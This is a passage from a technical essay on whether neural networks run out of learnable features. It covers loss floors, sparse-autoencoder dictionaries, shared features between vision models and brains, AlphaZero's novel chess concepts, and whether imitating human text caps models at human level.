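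The loss may follow a power law even when the data has no explicit power law. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who obtained this result with random walks on graphs. *Neural Scaling Universality* attributes part of the loss curve to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, this function alone makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. To the extent that this is right, the shape of the curve contains very little information about how many features remain to be learned.

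### How new data change the supply

*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) models a network that can learn only the features that are active somewhere in its training set. The number of these features grows as D^(1/(α₁+1)), where D is the number of training examples and a larger α₁ means that features become rare more quickly. If α₁ is 1, a hundred times as much data makes ten times as many features learnable. Extra parameters stop helping once there are about as many of them as learnable features, and a larger sample from the same source raises this limit.

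A new kind of data can add features that no amount of the old kind would make useful. For example, a model that predicts video has to represent how cloth folds and liquids splash in far more detail than written descriptions require. Even if text had a finite number of features and a model had learned them all, video would give it more to learn.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, changes the goal as well as the data. A feature that detects a subtle error in a proof may hardly affect the average loss on web text, but it could determine whether the model earns a reward. The theories here all describe learning from a fixed source of data, so we cannot use them to estimate how many such features there are. A model that had learned all the useful features of one source could start to benefit from size again once its developers changed the task.

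## Signs of saturation in trained models

If language models were running out of useful features to learn, their loss, the number of features researchers can extract from them, or their performance on tasks could level off. Each of these can also level off for reasons unrelated to features, so a plateau alone does not establish saturation.

### Estimates of the irreducible loss

The best-known estimate of the floor on language-model loss is the constant in the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69 in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to 240 of the original training runs and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is small compared with the total loss but large compared with the part that scaling can remove. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, that part is about 0.23 under the original fit (using its unrounded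 values) and about 0.16 under the new one, nearly a third less.

A more recent estimate is no more precise. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts the floor for recent web text at 0.317 per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. This figure is not comparable to Chinchilla's constant, which is per token, because a token usually covers several bytes. A model of 9.7 billion parameters from Delphi, an open family of language models, had a loss of 0.446 on this text, so its reducible loss could be anything from 0.11 to 0.19. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues name this uncertainty as the main limitation of their results.

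The floor is hard to estimate because a lower floor with a slower approach to it can fit the same data. Take two formulas for the loss of a model with x billion parameters:

1.8 + 0.5/x^0.35 and 1.7 + 0.6/x^0.27

Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the losses predicted by the two formulas never differ by more than 0.006. But to reach a loss of 1.81, a model needs about 71 trillion parameters according to the first formula and about 535 billion according to the second.

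Real training runs leave the same ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* took four published sets of runs and searched for formulas that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. When it extrapolated these formulas to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of the spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't reach the best fit, so the search includes formulas that a better procedure would exclude. But in an artificial example, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

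The exponents fitted to the Chinchilla data are also less certain than Hoffmann and colleagues reported. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The confidence interval for the exponent that governs how to divide compute between parameters and data was more than forty times as wide as the published one. The central estimate still supported Chinchilla's main finding that parameters and data should grow together.

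Choosing a different formula can remove the floor almost entirely. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the newer Farseer formula gave one near zero. The paper argues that Farseer may suit models with long contexts better, because a long stretch of code usually occurs only once in the data and so has only one recorded continuation. I don't find this argument convincing for new code, because the programmer could have chosen another variable name even if the data record only one.

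Measuring the uncertainty of text directly doesn't avoid the problem, since *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that such estimates converge extremely slowly. Saturation is easier to identify at short context lengths. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, different classes of model converged on the same losses at each context length as their training data grew. They had apparently learned nearly everything they could from a context of that length. This is real saturation, but a longer context lowers the minimum achievable loss.

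### What a floor says about features

Even knowing the floor exactly would not let us work out how many features there are. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the loss of an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probabilities. A record of fair coin tosses has a floor of about 0.69 per toss, and a model can reach it by always giving heads and tails equal odds. A list of the founding years of every village in a country has a floor near zero for a predictor that knows the facts, but it has far more features than the coin tosses, because a model has to learn thousands of separate facts to reach that floor.

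If features did run out, the loss would stop falling at some definite size, but as in the earlier example with a million features, a fitted floor might not predict this. Researchers can still detect reducible loss without knowing the true floor. Two models that both gave the true probabilities would agree, so if two models disagree, at least one still has something to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this disagreement by averaging the log-probabilities of separately trained models, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and comparing the loss of this pooled prediction with the models' average loss. For three copies of the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model, pooling lowered the loss by 0.011 per byte, so at least that much of the copies' average loss must be reducible.

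Disagreement falls slowly as models grow. Across the families the team studied, it was proportional to 1/N^γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces disagreement by only 17% to 37%.

Most of the reducible loss is error that the copies share, which would remain even after averaging many of them. With the floor at the top of its estimated range, disagreement between copies accounts for about 9% of the reducible loss of the Delphi models with 447 million parameters, and about 14% at 9.7 billion. The shared error fits the universality hypothesis quite well, because networks that learn the same features should also lack the same ones.

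Pooling the copies may also help to distinguish missing features from interference. Each copy arranges its feature directions differently, so much of the error from interference might average out. The large shared error would then come mainly from features that every copy lacks, or from computations that none of them can do. This is only a suggestion, because interference could also make every copy less confident in the same way, and averaging would not remove that. Nobody has yet compared the shared errors with the features inside the models.

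### Dictionaries with millions of entries

Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of a model's features, offer a more direct test. If a model has a limited number of features, a large enough dictionary should list them all, and a larger one should add nothing new. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The same year, OpenAI trained a 16-million-entry dictionary on GPT-4.

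Even the largest of these dictionaries, with 34 million entries, was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. Concepts that appear more often in text were more likely to have an entry. The missing boroughs could mean that the dictionary was too small, or that the model does not give each borough its own direction in that layer and produces the names in some other way or at some other depth.

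The size of a dictionary also overstates how many features it contains. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million entries in use. Some of the inactive entries may respond to very rare inputs, but training probably left many of them without a use.

All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so as much as 35% could remain unexplained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The missing part therefore contributes to the model's performance. It could consist of features too rare for the dictionary to learn, or of structure that no list of directions can capture.

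Newer dictionaries are not necessarily larger. The 2026 crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had only 131,072 entries, because it could find differences between the models without listing everything either one has learned.

For a small model, researchers can see what happens as the dictionary grows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice as large as the one before. Here are four of them:

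| Dictionary entries | Average entries active per token | Error in rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, and the last reduced it by 6%. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the error would level off at roughly 1.0, more than a third of its starting value.

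This suggests that few features are left to find, but there are other explanations. All eight dictionaries learned from the same 300 million tokens, which may be too few to train the rarer entries. The larger ones also used only about 43 entries at a time. If a typical activation contains more features than that, some error will remain no matter how many entries the dictionary has.

### Feature splitting and the lack of an agreed count

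Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary are finer versions of old ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary for the same model had three entries in its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If all the new entries were like this, the smaller dictionary would already have covered everything the larger one does, in less detail.

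Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry added information if the smaller dictionary then rebuilt activations more accurately, and duplicated information already there if accuracy fell. Testing every combination would take too long, so they approximated the test by counting an entry as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

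By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no counterpart among the smallest dictionary's 768 entries. When this entry was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Splitting therefore explains only some of the growth, and small dictionaries do miss information.

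Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" together. One with nine entries can have an entry for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training penalises active entries, so it favours the combined entries. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the number of entries could grow from 30 to 1,000 even though the model had learned nothing more.

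To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries of its own and used about four of them to express each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the matching entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

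The breakdown is only partial, because the second autoencoder explained about 55% of the variance in the directions. A direction for Einstein may contain something that "famous German scientist" does not. Even if it didn't, the model might still have to treat Einstein as a unit to produce his birth year. So it is unclear whether Einstein should count as one feature, several, or no extra feature.

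Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to produce such a list, though they tested only two fairly small models and leave open whether another method could. Dictionaries of the same size also differ when their autoencoders are trained with different random seeds.

The ceiling argument therefore has no agreed number for "all the features." Whether a dictionary keeps growing or stops improving is not evidence of whether the model has more to learn. Defining completeness by the loss instead would make the argument depend on the loss floor, which nobody has measured precisely enough.

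### The argument for a plateau at GPT-4's level

Around the end of 2024, one informal argument was that capabilities had levelled off near GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By then, models of about 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3, could match the original GPT-4. Training methods must therefore have improved enough for a small model to perform like a much larger one trained in the old way. By the same reasoning, a model of GPT-4's size trained with the new methods should perform like an old-style model ten times as large.

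The best ordinary models of late 2024 seemed to improve on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. If that modest gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in size, the next tenfold increase should bring no more than that, and probably less. This argument does not apply to models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Small models might also have caught up by learning from the outputs of larger ones, in which case the new methods would not help the largest models in the same way.

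Several replies questioned using size as a measure. Developers had trained many of the smaller models on far more text than was efficient for their size, so parameter counts understated the compute used to train them. By one estimate, a model with a third of the parameters could reach the same loss with ten times the data and about three times the compute. A small model that matches GPT-4 may therefore owe its performance to extra training as well as better methods.

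The same reply estimated that raw compute had grown only about fivefold since GPT-4. Even counting better methods, the models then in use had perhaps nine times GPT-4's effective compute, whereas GPT-4 had used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling laws depend on ratios, and on a logarithmic scale a ninefold increase is only about half as large as a 67-fold one. We should therefore expect a smaller jump in capability even without a plateau.

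Another reply was that larger models may gain abilities that don't show until developers find new ways to train and use them. For example, a model might be capable of long tasks on a computer while developers still test it mainly on short questions that earlier models could already answer. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be used to excuse almost any disappointing model. The reply about compute is stronger because it leads to a testable prediction, though at the time developers had published too little about their training runs for outsiders to test it.

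### What the capability index measures

Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates both the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. About 25 of the 41 points gained since GPT-4 came after o1.

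This rules out a plateau in overall capability at GPT-4's level. It does not test whether pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, has reached a limit, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and from inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Models of this kind were exempt from the original argument.

Inference compute is especially hard to interpret in terms of features. A model has the same weights whether it answers at once or works on a problem for an hour. In that hour it may use the same features many more times, so its score can rise even if its features are fixed. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but it can strengthen the use of existing features as well as create new ones. The index therefore doesn't measure how much of the progress required new features.

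A better test of saturation would compare models of different sizes before any reinforcement learning, trained on the same text and given the same amount of computation per answer. Even then, we would need to look at the loss as well as the benchmark scores, because the index has no fixed relationship to loss and could rise steadily while the loss falls more and more slowly.

### Ceilings on particular tasks

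An overall index can hide ceilings on individual tasks. In February 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for them in about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and some 2,400 new ones. They asked how well the best models could do for a given amount of pretraining compute, after developers had finished any further training. To keep a few outliers from setting the limit, they estimated the score that 98% of models at each level of compute do not exceed. They called this the capability boundary and described it with the curve

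score = y₀ + h·σ(a + b·z)

where z is the logarithm of pretraining compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants that the team fitted for each task.

They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the boundary hardly moved, and the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of the target. Those four cover broad knowledge, science questions, puzzles and reasoning about stories. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. The boundary for following instructions also moved, though less. The team then tested other open models released up to March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly held outside mathematics.

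A stable boundary is a limit on what developers have achieved with a given amount of compute, and more compute generally raises it. Zhang and colleagues chose a function that must level off, and benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so the curve's eventual flattening is not independent evidence that larger models stop improving.

The team also modeled how scores depend on parameters and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% in the earliest period to 94% in the latest on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. So the boundary on the knowledge test rose a lot at a fixed size, even though it was stable at a fixed amount of compute. One likely reason is that developers now train small models on much more text, which increases their compute without adding parameters.

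For knowledge, this kind of ceiling is a reason to build larger models. The estimated benefit of size on MMLU-Pro was clearly positive in the latest period, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training does not remove the advantage of a larger base model. We would expect this if knowledge consists of many separate facts that each take up some capacity. In mathematics, small models already score close to the maximum on the benchmark, which leaves little room for larger models to show an advantage, though harder problems could reveal one.

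The comparison with models that had only been pretrained supports this distinction. These models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so later training added little there, but they scored far below it on the MATH problems and on following instructions. A developer who tested only pretrained models could have concluded that progress in mathematics had stalled, even though most of the available improvement was still to come from later training.

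## Whether the features networks share are also human features

The networks in these comparisons learned mostly from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, so they may share features because they all picked up human concepts. If people already had every useful feature, that would be some reason to expect gains from scaling to fade near human-level performance. But networks could also share features that no person has, or learn human concepts first and then go beyond them.

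### Olah's curve

Olah's sketch of how interpretability changes as models get stronger combines these possibilities. Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. On this account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Around human-level performance, models start to become harder to interpret again because they use concepts that are crisp but alien to people.

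The curve tracks how well people can understand a model, so it predicts that models beyond human level will have different features, but it doesn't predict that gains will end. Hubinger also suspected that the final decline depends on who is trying to understand the models, and that people helped by AI systems might continue to understand them.

Olah later played down the curve in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the idea. He said he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a "vague intuition" based on informal observations of image models. Among models that classify handwritten digits, he found one with no hidden layer easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer very hard. Large convolutional models were perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1, which classify photographs, were easier still.

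Olah listed other explanations for this pattern. The models that are harder to interpret may have overfitted, learning accidental details of their training data. They may also have more superposition. These two explanations could be connected, because overfitted features respond to a few very specific cases, and superposition works best for rare features. The pattern might also be specific to vision. Olah suspected a mixture, with superposition as the main cause in language models. If superposition is the cause, a weak model may already have the human concept in a form that is harder to read.

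Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the group-theory experiments, doubted that the curve applies to language. In an exchange reproduced in the post, he pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the opposite of what Olah had found for images. The post's author replied that tiny transformers might belong with the simple models on the left of the curve, and current large models might still be in the stretch where models are hard to interpret. That could be true, but it makes the curve very hard to refute, because nobody has said where a given language model belongs on the strength axis. A commenter suggested that text lends itself to clean algorithms because it comes in discrete pieces, whereas an image model first has to turn pixels into something meaningful.

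Even for vision, larger models are not reliably easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reported this in 2023. Olah's example is compatible with that finding, because InceptionV1 is clearer than AlexNet but has far fewer parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. The 2026 neuron-matching results of Dravid and colleagues suggest how scale could change interpretability without improving it overall. As vision models grew, the neurons they shared with other models became more selective and the remaining neurons became less so, and an average over all neurons could hide both changes.

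### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

Researchers can test more directly whether network features are also human features by comparing networks with brain recordings. Chen and Bonner (2025) compared more than 200,000 dimensions of vision networks with such recordings in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. Each dimension was a principal component of a layer, one of a set of perpendicular directions ranked by how much the layer's activations vary along them.

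A component's universality score measures how well other networks predict its value on each image. Each prediction is a weighted sum of another network's activations, with weights that are fitted on some images and tested on others. The score is the median correlation between predicted and actual values across all the other networks. Brain similarity is calculated the same way, but with brain scans in place of the other network's activations. The scans came from eight people who looked at the same 872 photographs, and a component's brain similarity is the average correlation over the eight.

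Most components scored near zero on both universality (how common they were to other networks) and brain similarity. A small minority scored high on both, and very few resembled the brain without also being common to other networks. The pattern was similar for networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training task, where the correlations between universality and brain similarity were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.68 respectively.

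Part of this correlation arises because components with high variance are easier to predict from almost anything, including other networks and brains. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. Untrained networks also had shared components, which come from the statistics of the images alone, but those resembled the brain much less than the shared components of trained networks. So human vision does seem to share some of the features that networks learn in common.

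The shared components also capture more than edges and brightness. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Chen and Bonner mapped the 100 most universal components of a late layer and found clusters of animals, food, sports and people. Distances between images on this map had a correlation of 0.35 with distances between their captions. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was zero.

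They also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components and compared its table of image similarities with the brain's. The match did not get worse, and for trained networks it slightly improved. But a comparison of similarity tables depends mostly on the few directions in which images differ most, and thousands of finer ones would barely affect it, so this result is weak evidence that people and networks share only a handful of features.

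There is evidence that the brain uses those finer directions too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance of cortical activity follows a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. Describing human vision therefore takes more than the handful of components that may be enough to explain the usual similarity scores.

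### Which dimensions recur across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used a method that gives dimensions people can inspect. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects through 162 vision models and built a table of how similar each model found every pair of images. They then approximated each table S by

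S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per image and 50 columns, and no entry is negative. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it. For example, one column might have high values for animals and another for red things. Because the columns refer to the same images in every model, the team could match them one-to-one across models and measure how well they agreed, after correcting for chance.

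The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated runs of the procedure on one model, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models. Volunteers recruited online looked at the top images for about 1,000 dimensions and judged what the images had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most dimensions in the most universal group sorted images by meaning.

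Models with more universal dimensions also resembled biological vision more closely. A model's average universality correlated at 0.74 with how well its dimensions predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. It correlated at 0.76 with how well the model predicted which of three images people would pick as the odd one out.

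Those correlations compare very different models, including 25 that learned narrow tasks such as removing noise from images. These 25 had low universality and may be poor models of vision for other reasons. A comparison within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues predicted 42% of people's choices using only the more universal half of a model's dimensions and 37% using the other half, a consistent but small difference. Guessing would predict 33%.

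Universality was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.08) and with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification (−0.04). This fits poorly with the idea that models become more alike as they grow, though the evidence for that idea comes from quite different measures. Fifty dimensions cover only the broad organisation of everyday objects, which a modest model may already have learned.

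Two other details limit how far the result supports a purely human set of features. First, the less universal dimensions contributed as much to each model's similarity table as the universal ones. Second, the images and models favour human concepts. The photographs come from 1,854 categories that people use to name objects, and most of the models exist because people found their tasks useful. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge the bias in their choice of models and say they still need to test images with little relevance to people.

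Universality rose in eight of nine models that received further training on human similarity judgements. Making a network more human-like therefore seems to make it more like other networks, as we would expect if the features of human vision are close to those that networks share.

### Language models and brain scans

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies of language published since 2023. Most gave people and a language model the same text or speech, then predicted the brain's responses from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Several found that larger models gave better predictions, and in one the improvement was proportional to the logarithm of model size.

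But wider models supply more numbers to combine, which can improve the prediction even if the models have learned nothing extra. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same shape. After the correction, the advantage of larger models shrank, and in some cases they did worse than smaller ones. Width causes much the same problem for measures of similarity between networks.

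Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might encounter, already matched human brain scans nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement in predicting the next word did not improve the match, so the models were still learning something useful for prediction that the scans did not reflect. It could be something people don't represent, or something they represent in finer detail than a scanner can capture.

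López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains, though they accept that size and prediction accuracy do not fully explain it. Given the problem with width, the evidence that size itself helps looks weaker than they suggest. But the evidence that language models and brains share some structure does not depend on size helping.

### Where the match with the brain levels off

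Publicly available models differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of scale. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) therefore trained more than 600 vision models themselves, varying architecture, size and the number of training images. They measured how well each model predicted recordings from four areas of the monkey visual system, and how closely its pattern of mistakes matched that of primates, which they call behavioural alignment.

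With C as the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55/C^0.16

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4/C^0.06

where 1 is the highest score that the data allow. Between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, the first formula rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and is already close to its limit. The second rises from 0.19 to 0.54 and has a perfect score as its limit.

The second limit is not very reliable, because a curve that levels off at 0.8, such as 0.8 − 1.39/C^0.09, stays within about 0.01 of the fitted one over the same range. Even if the published formula is right, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Within those scales, there is stronger evidence that behavioural alignment kept improving after neural alignment had nearly stopped.

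The plateau appeared across architectures and in models trained without labels. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, and scale helped most with behaviour and least with the earliest visual areas. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, matched the neurons fairly well before any training. Some of the neural score therefore reflects the network's design and the statistics of images rather than learned features.

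A network can apparently make increasingly primate-like mistakes without becoming a better model of primate neurons. Either it reaches similar answers using different features, or a weighted sum of its activations is too crude to reveal the similarities. The plateau is in how closely models trained with current methods resemble the brain, and their accuracy continued to rise beyond it.

### When better vision models fit biology worse

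Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, go further and argue that the match is now declining. On a public benchmark of recordings from monkey IT, models predicted neural activity better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best explained roughly half of the variance. As accuracy rose further, the best match at each level of accuracy fell.

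A similar reversal appeared in a second set of recordings, tested with hundreds of models from a public library. About 30% of these models were as accurate as people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the monkey neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3, a model from 2019.

The third comparison concerns which parts of an image matter for recognition. People playing an online game highlighted the regions they considered useful for identifying an object. The researchers then calculated how much a small change to each pixel would affect each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched them less well. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Watermarks can help on a set of internet photographs because they happen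 to appear with certain kinds of object, but they would be useless to an animal.

These findings conflict with those of Gokce and Schrimpf less than they seem to. Both studies found that better performance eventually stops improving the match with neurons. Size did not necessarily cause the decline among public models, because the newest ones also differ in training data and methods. Linsley and colleagues found that neither the number of parameters nor the training data explained the differences among the more accurate models. The studies also measured different kinds of behaviour, and two systems can confuse the same pairs of objects while looking at different parts of the picture.

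Accurate networks do not have to use different features from people. Linsley and colleagues describe a training method that rewards a network both for classifying correctly and for relying on the image regions that people highlighted. It made the networks' strategies more human-like and improved their predictions of IT activity. Networks can therefore learn more human-like features if they are trained to, but ordinary training on internet images often produces other features that work just as well or better.

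### Chess concepts that people did not have

Chess allows a cleaner test of features beyond human knowledge. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can still be read from its activations. AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, so the structure of the game must favour them.

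AlphaZero also plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that help it do so and that people lack. They defined a concept as a direction v in the network's activations and searched for such directions as follows:

1. Before moving, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The team took the line it preferred and a clearly worse line from the same tree.
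2. They recorded the network's activations at each step, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the worse one.
3. They looked for the direction with the smallest total weight that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present throughout the better plan as in the worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

They concentrated on two late layers, where positions from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions spanned fewer directions at the network's input, so greater variety on the board does not explain the difference.

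The team then kept only the concepts that were both novel and teachable. A concept counted as novel if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It counted as teachable if another AI system, after being shown positions that illustrated the concept, learned more quickly how to play similar positions.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

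Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They first tried to solve positions that called for the new concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for such positions without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching. Schut and colleagues (2023) report gains of 6 to 42 percentage points in their preprint.

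With only four grandmasters, the size of the gain is very uncertain. Practice with this kind of puzzle could also explain some of the gain, because each grandmaster's later score was compared only with his own earlier one. The stronger evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar is that the very top players had missed moves that AlphaZero found.

Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found in AlphaZero often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people learn early on which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero forms these associations for itself. Much of its additional knowledge may therefore consist of new links between human concepts. But the team's selection method favours this result, because it kept only concepts that another system could learn from examples. It would probably have missed or discarded any much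 stranger features in AlphaZero.

### A shared core and divergence at the top

Networks could share a core of features with humans and still diverge from them, by keeping the human features they learned early and adding others as they improve. The evidence for a shared core comes mostly from broad differences between everyday images, such as whether a picture shows an animal or food, while the evidence for divergence comes from what else the most accurate systems do.

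The vision results, however, do not quite fit the idea that networks simply add new features and keep the human-like ones. If a network kept all its human-like features, predictions of neural activity could use those and ignore the rest. The decline that Linsley and colleagues report therefore suggests that some human-like features become weaker or disappear. Their method may exaggerate this, because for one of the benchmarks it first reduces each layer to a limited number of dimensions. Strong new features could displace the human-like ones from those dimensions even if the network still had them.

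AlphaZero is better evidence that networks can learn features people lack, because it had no human examples to imitate and its strength is not in doubt. Different networks could also share such features, since the rules of chess favour some concepts that people discovered and may equally favour others that people missed. Researchers could check by training a second self-taught program from another random seed and looking for counterparts of AlphaZero's novel concepts. If the second program had them too, universality would extend beyond human features. If it had different but equally useful ones, the strong form of universality would fail for the features that make a program better than human players.

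## Where a ceiling would lie relative to human performance

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, so its unfamiliar concepts do not establish what a language model can learn from text that people wrote. It would be a strange coincidence if networks stopped improving near human level, unless something linked what they can learn to what people can do. For language models, the obvious link is that they learn by imitating human writing.

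### The argument from imitation

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) points out that AI caught up with people on many benchmarks largely by learning to predict what people would do, and asks whether human performance is therefore a ceiling.

The best argument for a ceiling is that people wrote the training text. Each next word depends on what some person knew, noticed and wanted, so the features that help predict it should be the ones people use. Once a model represents all of those features cleanly, its remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of human choices, and it writes as people do, including their mistakes.

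A short proof supports the last step. Suppose k people answer the same questions, and person i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If the training data contain equal numbers of answers from each person, a perfect predictor learns the average

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model draws its answers from this distribution, its expected score is the average of the k people's scores, which can't be higher than the best person's score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a faithful imitator in this setting never beats the best person it imitates.

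Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, because existing human data by definition lacks new theorems and discoveries. They imagine a model that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and imitating those people further would not correct it. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world.

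### Predicting text and writing it

Predicting text can be much harder than writing it, because a writer needs only one acceptable continuation, while a predictor has to give a high probability to the word the writer actually chose. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but the predictor has to factor. Similarly, a scientist writing up results can copy them from an instrument, but to predict them a model would need to understand the experiment better than the scientist did beforehand. News reports record events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

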